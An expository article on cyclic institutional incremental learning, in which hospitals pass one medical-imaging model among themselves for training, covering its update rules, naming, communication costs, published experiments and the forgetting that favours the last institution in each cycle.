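# Cyclic institutional incremental learning: training one model in turn at several institutions, and its security risks

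## Training a shared model on data that cannot leave its owners

Cyclic institutional incremental learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on several institutions' data without any of them handing its data over. One institution trains the model for a fixed number of passes over its own records, then sends it to the next. After the last institution has finished, the model returns to the first and the cycle begins again. Researchers developed the method on medical images, with hospitals in mind. Much of the literature calls it cyclical weight transfer, and it can be called cyclic training for short.

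An experiment on photographs of the retina shows the need for a shared model. In *Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks*, Chang, Balachandar and colleagues (2017) divided 6,000 patients, half healthy and half diseased, among 20 simulated hospitals of 300 patients each. The models were trained to recognise diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. A model trained on one hospital's patients classified 49.8% of the test cases correctly, about the same as chance. A model trained at all 20 hospitals in turn reached 78.7%, the same as a model trained on all 6,000 patients in one place. Each hospital's patients were drawn at random from a single collection, so the conditions were about as favourable as they could be for the method.

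Some hospitals have too few cases to train a model on their own. Souza, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center distributed learning approach for Parkinson's disease classification*, used 1,817 brain scans from 83 centres, some of which had between one and four scans to train on. In *HarmonyTM*, a later paper on the same task, 21 of the 83 centres had fewer than five. Sheller, Reina and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Institutional Deep Learning Modeling Without Sharing Patient Data*, used brain-tumour scans from ten institutions, which contributed 70, 27, 17, 12, 11, 9, 6, 6, 4 and 3 patients.

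Even with enough scans, a model trained at one hospital may learn features of that hospital's scanner or patients instead of the disease, and then do badly elsewhere. Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Federated learning in medicine*, measured this by having models outline tumours and scoring the overlap with outlines drawn by experts, where 1 is a perfect match. On validation scans from all ten institutions, models trained at a single institution averaged 0.733, while a model trained on data from all ten reached 0.862.

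Chang and colleagues give several reasons not to copy all the records to one place: high-resolution images are bulky, there are legal and ethical barriers, and patient data are valuable, so their owners may prefer to keep them. Denissen, Laton and colleagues (2026), who linked hospitals in Brussels, Greifswald and Prague, put trust first in *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, since a data owner who fears misuse has little reason to share. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation can also slow or stop a transfer. Deleting names is not enough to anonymise brain scans, because software can reconstruct a patient's face from them. Ciupek, Malawski and Pieciak (2025) note in *Federated Learning* that proper anonymisation may involve masking the face, which interferes with the image. A pooled collection also goes out of date as clinics produce new scans,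 so someone has to repeat the transfer.

Sending a model in place of the data avoids much of this, but institutions still have paperwork to do. Chang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the model "does not contain any individually-identifiable patient information". That now looks too confident, because neural networks can memorise training examples. In *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025) favour a data-sharing agreement as a precaution, even when only model updates leave an institution. They describe one consortium that decided its project needed the same level of data protection as ordinary data sharing.

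### What training does

The models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The network that Denissen and colleagues used has 11,243,649 weights. When an institution "sends the model", it sends these numbers.

The loss is a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones on a given set of data. Training searches for weights that make the loss small, usually by gradient descent. The computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose a little (the gradient), then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. In practice, the computer takes a step after each small batch of examples rather than after the whole set. One pass over all of an institution's data is an epoch. In another of their experiments, Chang and colleagues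 gave each hospital 1,500 patients and used batches of 32, so each epoch took about 47 steps.

Validation data are examples that an institution keeps out of the training set and uses to check the model during training. They are necessary because a model can keep improving on its training examples while getting no better, or even worse, at new ones.

Training one model at several institutions requires deciding how much each institution's loss counts. *Cyclical Weight Consolidation* (Song, Wang and Wang, 2024) defines the aim as minimizing (1/K) Σₖ Lₖ, the plain average of the losses Lₖ at K institutions, so a hospital with 3 patients counts as much as one with 70. Federated averaging instead weights each institution by its share of the data. Basic cyclic training falls somewhere between the two, because every hospital gets the same number of epochs but an epoch at a large hospital contains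 more steps.

### Four arrangements

In **pooled training**, the ordinary method, the institutions copy their records to one place and train the model on all of them shuffled together, so a batch can mix patients from different hospitals. This is impossible when the data cannot move. Most studies can still use pooled training as a baseline because the researchers already have all the data and only simulate the separation. Denissen and colleagues used a real network, so they could make the comparison only for the part of their project that used public scans.

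**Federated averaging** has the institutions train in parallel. McMahan and colleagues introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), and Ciupek and colleagues, who reviewed 154 studies in medical imaging, found it in common use for every type of image and every task they considered. At the start of a round the server sends the current weights, x, to the institutions. Institution k holds nₖ of the n records in the whole group. It starts from x, trains on its own data for a set number of epochs, and arrives at new weights xₖ, which it returns. The server then computes

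x′ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) xₖ

and sends x′ out to begin the next round. The formula applies to each of the model's millions of numbers separately: the new value of any one of them is the average of the values that the institutions returned, with larger institutions counting for more. For the ten brain-tumour institutions n is 165, so the largest has a share of 70/165, or 42%, and the smallest a share of 3/165, which is under 2%.

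It is not obvious that averaging separately trained models should give a good model. The simplest case shows why it can. Let every institution take a single gradient step using all its data, with gradient gₖ and learning rate η, so that xₖ = x − ηgₖ. The shares nₖ/n add up to 1, and the average is therefore

x′ = x − η Σₖ (nₖ / n) gₖ.

The sum on the right is the gradient of the loss on the pooled data, so the round gives the same result as one step of pooled training, without any records leaving their institutions. With more local steps, the results generally differ, because each institution computes its later gradients from its own updated copy of the model, and the copies diverge before the server averages them. However, more local steps allow more training per transfer.

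Implementations vary in which institutions contribute to each round. In Denissen and colleagues' network, the server picked two of the three hospitals' models each round and averaged them, again weighting by sample size.

In **single-pass training**, each institution trains the model once, in whatever way it chooses (usually until the loss on its validation data stops falling), and passes it to the next. The model is finished after the last institution trains it, with no averaging needed.

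**Cyclic training** repeats that circuit and trains the model for a fixed number of epochs, often one, at each stop. Keeping each stop short limits how much the model forgets from earlier ones.

Some groups have practical reasons to prefer a travelling model to a server. Song and colleagues point to groups whose members have very different network connections or hardware, and to hospitals that do not want a third party involved and insist on control over their own model. Souza and colleagues are more concerned with the smallest contributors. If a hospital has three patients and the batch size is five, it takes one step per epoch under either scheme. Federated averaging then scales the effect of that step down to the hospital's share, under 2% in the example above, whereas cyclic training keeps the step at full size until later training overwrites it.

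### One method under many names

The literature is hard to search because nearly every group that adopted the method renamed it. Chang and colleagues used the terms "single weight transfer" and "cyclical weight transfer" in a 2017 preprint, later published as the journal article *Distributed deep learning networks among institutions for medical imaging* (2018). Also in 2018, Sheller and colleagues, a team from Intel and the University of Pennsylvania, called the same two procedures "institutional incremental learning" and "cyclic institutional incremental learning". The team's 2020 paper states this equivalence explicitly.

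"Incremental" here means that the institutions train the model in succession, each starting from the weights the previous one left. The neighbouring field of continual learning is concerned with models trained on a series of new tasks. Song and colleagues distinguish cyclic training from it because the model returns repeatedly to the same institutions instead of moving on to a new task.

The term "round-robin learning" comes from telecommunications. In *Privacy Preserving QoE Modeling using Collaborative Learning*, Ickin, Vandikas and Fiedler (2019) used it for training a model on three groups of users in turn to predict how satisfied people are with web browsing. Unfortunately, they also equate it with "ring all-reduce", a term that normally refers to a way for computers in a ring to add up their gradients until all of them hold the same total.

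Later writers tend to classify methods by whether the institutions train at the same time. *Rethinking Architecture Design for Tackling Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2021) contrasts parallel with serial methods, and *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2023) contrasts parallel with sequential ones. Both use federated averaging as the example of a parallel method and cyclic training as the example of a serial or sequential one. *TriCon-SF* (2025), a paper on healthcare data, also uses the term "serial federated learning".

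Sheller and colleagues use "federated learning" to mean the parallel method with a server and treat cyclic training as a rival to it, whereas Song and colleagues count cyclic training as a form of federated learning. A claim that "federated learning" beats some alternative, or resists some attack, may therefore apply to cyclic training in one paper but not in another.

| Source | Pooled training | Federated averaging | Single-pass training | Cyclic training |
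|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | centrally hosted data | – | single weight transfer | cyclical weight transfer |
| Sheller and colleagues | data-sharing | federated learning | institutional incremental learning | cyclic institutional incremental learning |
| Ickin and colleagues | centralized learning | federated learning | – | round-robin learning |
| Song and colleagues | – | parallel federated learning | – | serial federated learning |
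| Souza and colleagues | central learning | federated learning | – | traveling model |

The scheme occasionally goes by two other names. The survey *Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) classes the work of both Chang and Sheller as "ring" methods, after the shape of the route, and *Federated Learning for Commercial Image Sources* (2025) presents the scheme as "Fed-Cyclic". The similarly named "cyclic client participation", the subject of *Communication-Efficient Federated AUC Maximization with Cyclic Client Participation* (2026), is a different arrangement in which institutions join federated rounds in a fixed, repeating order, for instance to fit around a hospital's maintenance windows. The cycle there determines which institutions take part in each round, rather than passing one model from each institution to the next.

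According to Sheller and colleagues, cyclic training and federated averaging can share most of their software and infrastructure, except for the aggregator, which does the averaging. A server that collects models from many institutions in the same round can also compare them and look for outliers. An institution in a cycle receives only its predecessor's model, with all the earlier contributions already mixed in, so it cannot make this comparison. The Fed-Cyclic scheme allows a server to relay the model so that the recipient does not learn who trained it last, but this does not by itself restore the comparison, because only one model passes through the server at a time. What do institutions gain by passing a single model among them, and what risks do they create for their own records and for the model that later institutions will train when no one compares the contributions?

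## How one training cycle runs

Suppose that M institutions want to train a model in a cycle. The procedure has six steps.

1. The institutions agree on the network's architecture, how each of them will prepare its data, the order of visits, and how many epochs the model will spend at each institution per visit.
2. The first institution sets the weights to starting values, usually random ones.
3. It trains the model on its own data for the agreed number of epochs and sends the new weights to the second institution.
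4. The second institution does the same, starting from the weights it received, then the third, and so on until all M have trained the model. This completes one cycle.
5. The last institution sends the weights to whichever institution comes first in the next cycle, and the group repeats steps 3 and 4.
6. The group stops when the model no longer improves, or after a number of cycles fixed in advance, and every institution receives a copy of the result.

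Both stopping rules appear in *Rethinking Architecture Design for Tackling Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*. A fixed number of cycles is easier to apply, because improvement is hard to measure when no institution can see the others' validation data.

Institutions need to agree on data preparation because a network can learn differences in file handling as if they were differences between patients. The brain scans that Sheller and colleagues used in 2020 all had the same orientation and 1 mm resolution, with the skull removed. Institutions also need a common rule for labelling. If one hospital outlines the swelling around a tumour as part of the tumour and the next does not, training at each hospital partly undoes the training at the one before.

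The learning rate is harder to agree on, because people usually choose it by trying several values and comparing the results. Sheller and colleagues chose theirs by training on the pooled data, which a real group could not do. The best value for pooled training may also be wrong for a cycle. Souza and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for their pooled model but 0.0001 for the travelling one, partly because several of their centres had fewer than five scans to train on and needed smaller steps.

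### The update rule

Write x(m,k) for the weights after k gradient steps at the m-th institution in the cycle. Every step is ordinary gradient descent:

x(m,k+1) = x(m,k) − η gₘ(x(m,k))

Here η is the learning rate and gₘ is the gradient of the loss on a batch of the m-th institution's data. After K steps the institution passes the weights on, so the next one starts where it stopped:

x(m,0) = x(m−1,K)

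The first institution starts from x, the weights left by the previous cycle, and the cycle ends with x′ = x(M,K). The notation follows *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*.

With two institutions and one step each, a whole cycle fits on one line:

x′ = x − η g₁(x) − η g₂(x − η g₁(x))

If the two hold equal amounts of data, a round of federated averaging gives

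x′ = x − (η/2) g₁(x) − (η/2) g₂(x)

The cycle computes its second gradient at weights that the first institution has already changed. It also applies both steps in full, whereas averaging halves them. With M institutions, averaging divides each step by M, so at the same learning rate a cycle can move the weights up to about M times as far as a round of averaging. Sheller and colleagues warned in 2018 that averaging lowers the effective learning rate in this way. A cycle and a round are therefore different amounts of training, even though both use the same data.

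*Tram-FL* (Maejima, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle as gradient descent on a single stream of batches, which the institutions supply in turn. Pooled training also uses a single stream, but shuffles it. In a cycle, a long run of batches from one hospital can pull the model towards that hospital's patients and away from those of earlier hospitals, which causes forgetting.

The formula gives every institution the same number of steps, K, but the usual rule is to train for a fixed number of epochs, which takes more steps at institutions with more data. In Sheller and colleagues' 2020 study, each scan supplied 155 slices and a batch held 64. An epoch would take about 213 steps at the institution with 88 patients and 10 steps at the one with 4, before either set any patients aside for validation. Visits can also be shorter than an epoch. In *TriCon-SF*, each institution divides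 its data into segments and trains on only one per visit.

Maejima and colleagues recalculate the number of batches for each institution at the start of every cycle, aiming for each label to appear about equally often over the whole of training. Suppose that 80% of hospital A's records come from healthy people and 20% from people with a disease, while hospital B has only diseased patients. With batches of 20, five batches at A and three at B give an expected 80 healthy and 80 diseased records. An institution whose data would only worsen the balance gets no batches and misses that cycle. However, institutions have to tell each other how many records they hold with each label, which can reveal a hospital's mix of cases.

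### What the institutions pass on

The institutions must pass on at least the model's weights. Many of these studies use the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (the first moment) and one of their squares (the second moment). Adam uses them to set the direction and size of each weight's next step. An institution that received only the weights would have to rebuild these averages from zero at every visit. In 2020, Sheller and colleagues passed on both moments with the model so that training could continue where it had stopped.

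With these settings, the optimizer's second-moment estimate reflects roughly the last 1,000 steps. An institution that takes 10 steps per visit therefore uses step sizes determined mostly by other institutions' data.

Sending two extra numbers per weight triples the size of the transfer. At four bytes each, the 11 million weights of Denissen and colleagues' network take up 45 megabytes, or 135 with Adam's moments. Maejima and colleagues use a simpler optimiser with one extra number per weight, the momentum, and compress it to 8 bits or fewer before each hand-over. With 8-bit momentum, Denissen and colleagues' network would need about 56 megabytes. In Maejima and colleagues' experiments, the reduction in traffic outweighed the loss in accuracy up to a certain level of compression.

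Some training software returns only the change in the weights. A federated server can add the change to the model it sent out, but the next institution in a cycle does not have the model the change applies to. In NVFlare, NVIDIA's software for federated learning, each institution therefore adds the change to the model it received and sends on the full weights. In the peer-to-peer version, described in NVFlare's *Client Controlled Workflows*, a server monitors for stalled jobs but never handles the model. At the end, the last institution sends the finished model to all the others. In another version, the server relays the model and saves a copy, by default after every cycle.

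### Who trains next

The simplest choice is a fixed order. Sheller and colleagues went from the smallest institution to the largest in every cycle, after an initial trial in which this worked better than the reverse order. They do not explain why, but they observe elsewhere that serial training favours institutions that train late, so finishing with the institution that has the most patients may help.

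Souza and colleagues compared a fixed order with a new random order in each cycle, with one, two or five epochs of training per visit. The random order did better in all three cases. They scored models by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients above healthy people (50% is chance). With one or two epochs per visit, the randomly ordered models matched the pooled model's 80.57% after 24 or more cycles, but with five epochs neither order matched it. Souza and colleagues suggest that a changing order imitates the shuffling of batches in pooled training and keeps the model from always finishing at the same centre. However, they drew their fixed order at random once, at the start, so they did not test a carefully chosen one.

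The convergence proofs in *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* also assume a new random order every cycle, so a group that keeps to a fixed order cannot assume that they apply. NVFlare offers fixed and random orders, a shuffled order without repetition in consecutive rounds, and an order that the user specifies. In *TriCon-SF*, the server draws the random order. In NVFlare's peer-to-peer version, the last institution in each cycle works out the next order, which gives it some control over who trains last.

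Maejima and colleagues visit the institutions with the most batches first instead of choosing the order at random. They do this because their method gives more batches to institutions with a balanced mix of labels, and training early on one-sided data would skew the model. The one exception is that the last institution in a cycle also trains first in the next, so five institutions need four hand-overs per cycle instead of five.

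Trust can also restrict the order. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust-Network-Based Federated Learning Framework for Multi-Center Aging Clock Prediction*, consider medical centres that will send a model to some partners but not to others. They treat each permitted hand-over as a one-way link and send the model only along these links. Their comparison with federated averaging used single passes, which are easier to arrange than cycles under this rule. If A will send to B and B will send to C, the three can complete a single pass, but a cycle also requires C to be willing to send to A.

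### Transfers and time

A cycle among M institutions takes M transfers of the model. This is half of the roughly 2M transfers in a round of federated averaging, where the server sends the model to every institution and every institution sends one back.

The count leaves out validation. In federated averaging, each institution tests the averaged model when it arrives and returns the score with its update, so the group learns how one model performs on everyone's validation data with almost no extra communication. In a cycle, the weights change at every stop, and normally only the institution that trained a version and the one that receives it ever hold that version. To test one version everywhere, the group has to send out copies. Sheller and colleagues pointed this out in 2018 and counted one extra copy per institution per cycle, which brings the total back to about 2M.

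The group could skip two of those copies, because the last institution already has the model at the end of the cycle and the institution that trains next receives it anyway. That leaves 2M − 2 transfers, or 18 for ten institutions, against 20 for federated averaging. The copies for testing do not need Adam's moments, so the reduction in data sent is larger if both schemes otherwise send the moments. Cyclic training also needs someone to collect the scores, a job the server already does in federated averaging. Sheller and colleagues conclude that cyclic training with full validation is arguably more complex than federated averaging.

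A relay server like the optional one in *Federated Learning for Commercial Image Sources* adds traffic because each hand-over then takes an upload and a download. Ten institutions need 20 transfers per cycle, excluding testing. Testing the model at every institution raises the total to 28, well above the figure for federated learning.

Federated averaging has a clearer advantage in training time. Institutions in a cycle train one after another, so a cycle takes the sum of their training times. In a round of federated averaging they train simultaneously, so the round takes as long as its slowest member. The size of the advantage depends on how evenly the data are spread. In Sheller and colleagues' 2018 study, the largest of the ten institutions had 70 of the 165 brain-tumour patients. If training took one minute per patient everywhere, a cycle would last 165 minutes and a round 70. If the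 same patients were spread evenly, the cycle would still take 165 minutes but the round only 16.5.

| | Cyclic training | Cyclic training, tested everywhere each cycle | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model transfers, M institutions | M | 2M − 2 | 2M |
| Model transfers, ten institutions | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Training time | sum of all institutions | sum of all institutions | slowest institution |
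| Training time, brain-tumour example | 165 minutes | 165 minutes | 70 minutes |

These figures cover one pass over every institution's data and exclude the time for transfers and testing. The total time also depends on how many cycles or rounds the model needs. A cycle and a round change the weights by different amounts, so there is no reason to expect the model to need the same number of each.

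Cyclic training saves more communication compared with methods that average models without a server. In gossip averaging, each institution keeps its own model and exchanges it with its neighbours. Ten institutions that all exchange models with one another make 90 transfers per round. Maejima and colleagues make this comparison in general terms and accept a longer running time in exchange for less communication. They intend their method for groups of up to around a hundred institutions. For larger networks, they suggest dividing the institutions into clusters, each with its own circulating model, and synchronising the models from time to time, but they have not tested this.

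Because only one model travels between institutions, an institution that drops out can also interrupt training. NVFlare's peer-to-peer version aborts the whole job if an institution fails to report for too long. Maejima and colleagues propose that each institution keep its copy until the next one confirms receipt. If no confirmation came, the sender would pass the model to another institution, and the group would lose at most one institution's updates. They have not yet measured this proposal either.

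### Chang's experiments

The case for cycling through the institutions repeatedly began with experiments by Chang and colleagues in 2017. They used retinal photographs from a public competition and kept only left eyes, because a patient's two eyes tend to have the same diagnosis. They left out mild cases so that the model only had to separate healthy eyes from clearly diseased ones. They then sampled 1,500 patients for each of four simulated institutions, plus 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. They kept the institutions this small because, with more patients, a single institution might have trained a good model alone.

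Models trained at one institution classified 56.3% of the test cases correctly on average. Averaging the outputs of the four institutions' models raised this to 60.0%. Single-pass training reached 68.1%. For cyclic training, Chang and colleagues varied how long the model stayed at each institution and repeated every setting three times. Visits of 5, 10 or 20 epochs averaged 76.1%, and visits of 1, 2 or 4 epochs averaged 77.5%. The pooled model reached 78.7%.

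They repeated the comparison on mammograms, where the model had to tell malignant from benign masses, and on everyday photographs from 20 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers.

| Test accuracy, four institutions | Retina | Mammograms | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institution alone, average | 56.3% | 55.7% | 32.0% |
| Averaged outputs of four separate models | 60.0% | 61.1% | 38.6% |
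| Single-pass training | 68.1% | 61.1% | 37.9% |
| Cyclic training, 5 to 20 epochs per visit | 76.1% | 67.2% | 47.1% |
| Cyclic training, 1 to 4 epochs per visit | 77.5% | 69.2% | 48.3% |
| Pooled training | 78.7% | 70.7% | 48.9% |

Cyclic training did much better than single-pass training on all three collections. On the mammograms and ImageNet, a single pass did no better than averaging the outputs of separate models, so most of the benefit of passing a model between institutions came from returning it to each one for more training.

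The evidence for short visits is weaker. On the retinal images the difference was statistically significant, but accuracy did not rise steadily as visits got shorter. It was 76.1% at five epochs, 77.4% at four, 77.8% at two and 77.3% at one. The mammogram test set had only 229 images, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is larger than the two-point difference between long and short visits. Short visits also require more transfers. For the same amount of training, handing over after every epoch takes 20 times as many as handing over after every 20. Chang and colleagues consider longer visits a reasonable choice where hand-overs are difficult.

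In the 20-hospital experiment, the rise from 49.8% to 78.7% mainly shows the value of more data, since each added hospital brought 300 more patients. Pooled training on the same patients did no better, which is stronger evidence for the method.

All of these institutions were random splits of one dataset, with equal numbers of patients and the same proportion of diseased cases (or nearly so, for the mammograms). Batches from one institution therefore look much like batches from any other, and the order of training hardly matters. Chang and colleagues list this as a limitation. According to Sheller and colleagues, the version published in 2018 also included tests in which one institution had low-resolution images, or fewer images with an unusual balance of classes. The simulation also had a shared validation set of 3,000 patients, which Chang and colleagues used to decide when to lower the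 learning rate. Real institutions that cannot share data would have no such set.

### Two hospitals with separate data

Remedios, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed deep learning for robust multi-site segmentation of CT imaging*, tried the method on data that were actually held at different sites. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center each had CT scans of patients with head injuries, and the model had to outline the haematomas (collections of clotted blood). NIH had 17 scans for training and 10 for testing, and Vanderbilt had 10 for training and 8 for testing. Because there were so few scans, the researchers cut 1,000 small patches from each one.

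The two institutions exchanged the model's weights through a directory on a third server that both could reach over a secure connection. Identical scripts at each institution loaded the weights, trained the model for one epoch and saved the updated weights for the other institution. Neither institution had to open its own data to outside connections. Training stopped when the validation loss had not improved by at least 0.0001 in ten epochs.

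Remedios and colleagues point out that success was not guaranteed, because the institutions had acquired their scans differently and different people had drawn the reference outlines. The haematomas also differed in volume, averaging 13,700 cubic millimetres at NIH and 41,000 at Vanderbilt. The scores below again measure overlap with the reference outlines.

| Training | NIH test scans | Vanderbilt test scans |
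|---|---|---|
| NIH only | 0.512 | 0.690 |
| Vanderbilt only | 0.407 | 0.745 |
| Both in turn | 0.552 | 0.725 |

The shared model had the best average overlap score, 0.64, against 0.60 for the NIH model and 0.58 for the Vanderbilt model. All the models scored higher on the Vanderbilt scans, even the one trained only at NIH, probably because overlap scores tend to be higher for larger objects. NIH gained from taking part, since the shared model did significantly better on its patients than its own model. Vanderbilt's own model remained slightly ahead on Vanderbilt's patients, although with eight test scans the difference was not significant. An institution in Vanderbilt's position would have reason to take part only if it valued a model that also works elsewhere.

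A follow-up paper, *Distributed deep learning across multisite datasets for generalized CT hemorrhage segmentation* (Remedios, Roy and colleagues, 2020), tested models on scans from two other institutions that had taken no part in training. The shared model scored 0.690 on these scans, and the two single-site models averaged 0.646. This is better evidence that the shared model had learned something general, because no model was tested on scans from a site where it had trained.

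The 2019 study had no pooled model for comparison, so it cannot show how much accuracy the institutions lost by keeping their data apart. *Relay learning* (2023) also had no pooled model, because its CT images never left their hospitals. It covers a related relay scheme at five hospitals, with three more for testing, and its model located the midline of the brain. The eight hospitals held 12,281 images in all.

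## Why the model forgets earlier institutions

The basic procedure does nothing to preserve what the model learned at earlier institutions. The model can therefore get worse on their data, which is called forgetting, and the loss can be almost total. *Data Efficiency and Transfer Robustness in Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2025) describes a model that could outline cells in one collection of images and was then trained further on a second collection, of histology images. Its overlap score on the first collection fell from 0.855 to 0.080. A model trained on both collections together did reasonably well on each, so the network was able to learn both.

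In a cycle the model does come back to each institution, but it loses ground between visits.

### A two-institution example

*Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* gives an example in which the model has a single weight, x. Institution 1 has the loss x²/2 + x, which is lowest at x = −1. Institution 2 has the loss x²/2 − x, which is lowest at x = +1. The average of the two losses is x²/2, so the best shared model is x = 0.

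The gradient at institution 1 is x + 1, so a step with learning rate η takes x to x − η(x + 1). The distance from −1 was x + 1 and is now (1 − η)(x + 1). After K steps it has shrunk by the factor r = (1 − η)^K. A visit to institution 1 therefore changes the weight as follows:

x → rx − (1 − r)

At institution 2 the distance from +1 shrinks by the same factor:

x → rx + (1 − r)

If institution 2 goes second, a whole cycle gives

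x′ = r(rx − (1 − r)) + (1 − r) = r²x + (1 − r)²

Every cycle multiplies the influence of the starting value by r², which is less than 1, so the weight settles at the value that a cycle leaves unchanged. Setting x′ = x gives

x = (1 − r)² / (1 − r²) = (1 − r) / (1 + r)

That is the weight after institution 2's visit, and its negative is the weight after institution 1's visit. The weight alternates between these two values for as long as training continues.

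A round of federated averaging instead gives

x′ = ½(rx − (1 − r)) + ½(rx + (1 − r)) = rx

The opposite pulls cancel, and x shrinks to 0. (With several steps per round, averaging gets exactly the right answer here only because the two losses have the same curvature.)

With η = 0.1 and ten steps per visit, r is about 0.35 and the weight swings between −0.48 and +0.48. Institution 1's loss is −0.37 just after its own visit and 0.60 just after institution 2's, compared with 0 at the best shared model.

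The same thing happens in a much older family of algorithms that minimise a sum of losses by taking them in turn. *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization* (Bertsekas, 2015) reports that a constant step size typically makes the weights settle at a different point for each position in the cycle, even in problems as simple as fitting a straight line.

### Why short visits help

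With one step per visit instead of ten, r is 0.9 and the swings shrink from 0.48 to 0.05. The average loss at the end of a cycle falls from 0.117 to 0.0014. This takes no extra computation, because each institution needs about 22 steps in both cases to reduce the influence of the starting value to 1%. But one-step visits spread those steps over 22 cycles instead of two or three, so the model moves between institutions about ten times as often.

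This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that visits of one to four epochs did slightly better than longer ones. *Investigation of distributed learning for automated lesion detection in head MR images* found the same tendency, with two epochs per visit working best for aneurysms and one for brain metastases. However, very short visits are wasteful if the number of cycles is limited. In an experiment in *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, accuracy rose as visits lengthened from one step to five, then fell as they lengthened to ten.

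A lower learning rate has much the same effect as a shorter visit. When ηK is small, the swing is roughly ηK/2, so ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01 also give swings of about 0.05. Bertsekas notes that gradually reducing the learning rate can eliminate the oscillation, but progress near the end is then slow. *HarmonyTM* used an exponentially decaying learning rate. *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* found in its experiments that the best learning rate for sequential training was lower than for federated averaging, and lower still when the institutions' data differed more.

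### The last institution's influence

The model in the example ends each cycle at +0.48, on institution 2's side of the best shared value, only because institution 2 trained last. The same algebra works for a longer chain. If every institution has a loss of this shape with its own best value, the weight at the end of a cycle settles at a weighted average of those values, and each institution counts r times as much as the one after it. With ten institutions and ten-step visits, the last one has 65% of the influence and the first has 0.005%. With one-step visits the figures are 15% and 6%, much closer to an equal share of 10%. (Harmful changes made early in a cycle can fade in the same way.)

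Real networks also do better on the data they were trained on last. In *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning*, Tirana, Tsigkari and colleagues (2025) studied a related scheme in which a server trains part of the network on each institution's data in sequence. The finished model did better on the labels at the end of the sequence.

Huang, Bert and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Incremental Transfer Learning*, tested how an institution's position in the training order affects accuracy. They divided photographs of ten kinds of object among five simulated institutions and added noise to one institution's images. Over 30 repeats of cyclic training, accuracy averaged 52.5% when the noisy institution was third and 50.2% when it was last. The order can also matter when participants have different amounts of data, as *Exploring Federated Learning for Thermal Urban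 Feature Segmentation* (2025) found for two cities. With five participants, though, a random order and a fixed one gave similar results.

Some institution trains last even when the order changes every cycle. In the two-institution example, randomizing the order each cycle reduces the typical error at the end of a cycle from 0.053 to 0.017 with one-step visits. With ten-step visits, the error falls only from 0.48 to 0.43, because the most recent visit outweighs all the earlier ones. This may be why Souza and colleagues' randomly ordered models matched pooled training with one or two epochs per visit but not with five.

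### Adjusting for unequal data

The standard remedy for forgetting in continual learning is to keep some old examples and mix them into later training. Institutions that cannot share records need other methods.

Some institutions may have more patients than others, or more patients with a particular disease. Balachandar, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Accounting for data variability in multi-institutional distributed deep learning for medical imaging*, developed adjustments for both differences and tested them on simulated institutions with retinal photographs and chest X-rays. To adjust for unequal amounts of data, they made the number of training steps at each institution proportional to its number of records. This is already roughly the case when every institution trains for the same number of epochs with the same batch size. In the retinal split with the most unequal sizes, the model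 reached 98.6% of the accuracy of a model trained on the pooled data. They also tried varying the learning rate over the cycle.

To handle unequal labels, they either drew each batch so that rare labels appeared more often or gave rare labels more weight in the loss. In the retinal split with the most unequal labels, these methods reached 98.6% and 99.1% of pooled accuracy, respectively. In the worked example, balancing the labels would move the institutions' best values closer together, so the model would swing less between them.

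Balanced sampling uses only each institution's own label counts and adds nothing to the hand-over. Proportional steps require the group to agree on step counts, which reveals roughly how many records each member holds. But reweighting can't help an institution that has no cases of some disease, and Song and colleagues consider these adjustments inadequate when institutions have no labels in common.

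### Protecting the weights that matter elsewhere

Song and colleagues' own method, cyclical weight consolidation, restrains the weights instead. Each institution estimates how much every weight matters to its loss, and these estimates travel with the model. The next institution then trains on a modified loss:

L′ = L + σ Σᵢ Cᵢ (xᵢ − vᵢ)²

Here L is the institution's ordinary loss, xᵢ is the i-th weight, and vᵢ is the value that weight had when the model arrived. Cᵢ is the sum of the importance estimates from earlier visits, and σ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty for changing a weight therefore grows with that weight's importance to other institutions. At the start of each new cycle, the group multiplies every Cᵢ by a number γ below 1, so that old estimates count for less and the model can still adapt.

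In the two-institution example, if each institution trains until its loss stops falling, the weight jumps between −1 and +1. Adding the penalty λ(x − v)²/2 to each loss reduces these swings to ±1/(1 + 2λ), or ±0.33 for λ = 1, however long each visit lasts. Shorter visits would also limit the swings in a model with one weight, but in a network with millions of weights, the penalty can hold some in place and leave others free to change.

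Song and colleagues tested this with four simulated institutions, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They varied how unevenly the labels were spread across the institutions.

| Test accuracy | Plain cyclic training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, very uneven labels | 85.54% | 97.97% |
| Digits, mildly uneven labels | 98.15% | 98.26% |
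| Photographs, very uneven labels | 24.92% | 42.04% |
| Photographs, mildly uneven labels | 47.38% | 50.50% |

The gain is large when the institutions' labels differ most and small when the model has little to forget. On skin disease images, average accuracy across three levels of unevenness, with each disease weighted equally, rose from 44.25% to 52.27%. All these figures are the best test scores reached at any point in training, and a real group could not identify that point so easily. Using the best score probably raises the scores of plain cyclic training more, because its accuracy fluctuates more.

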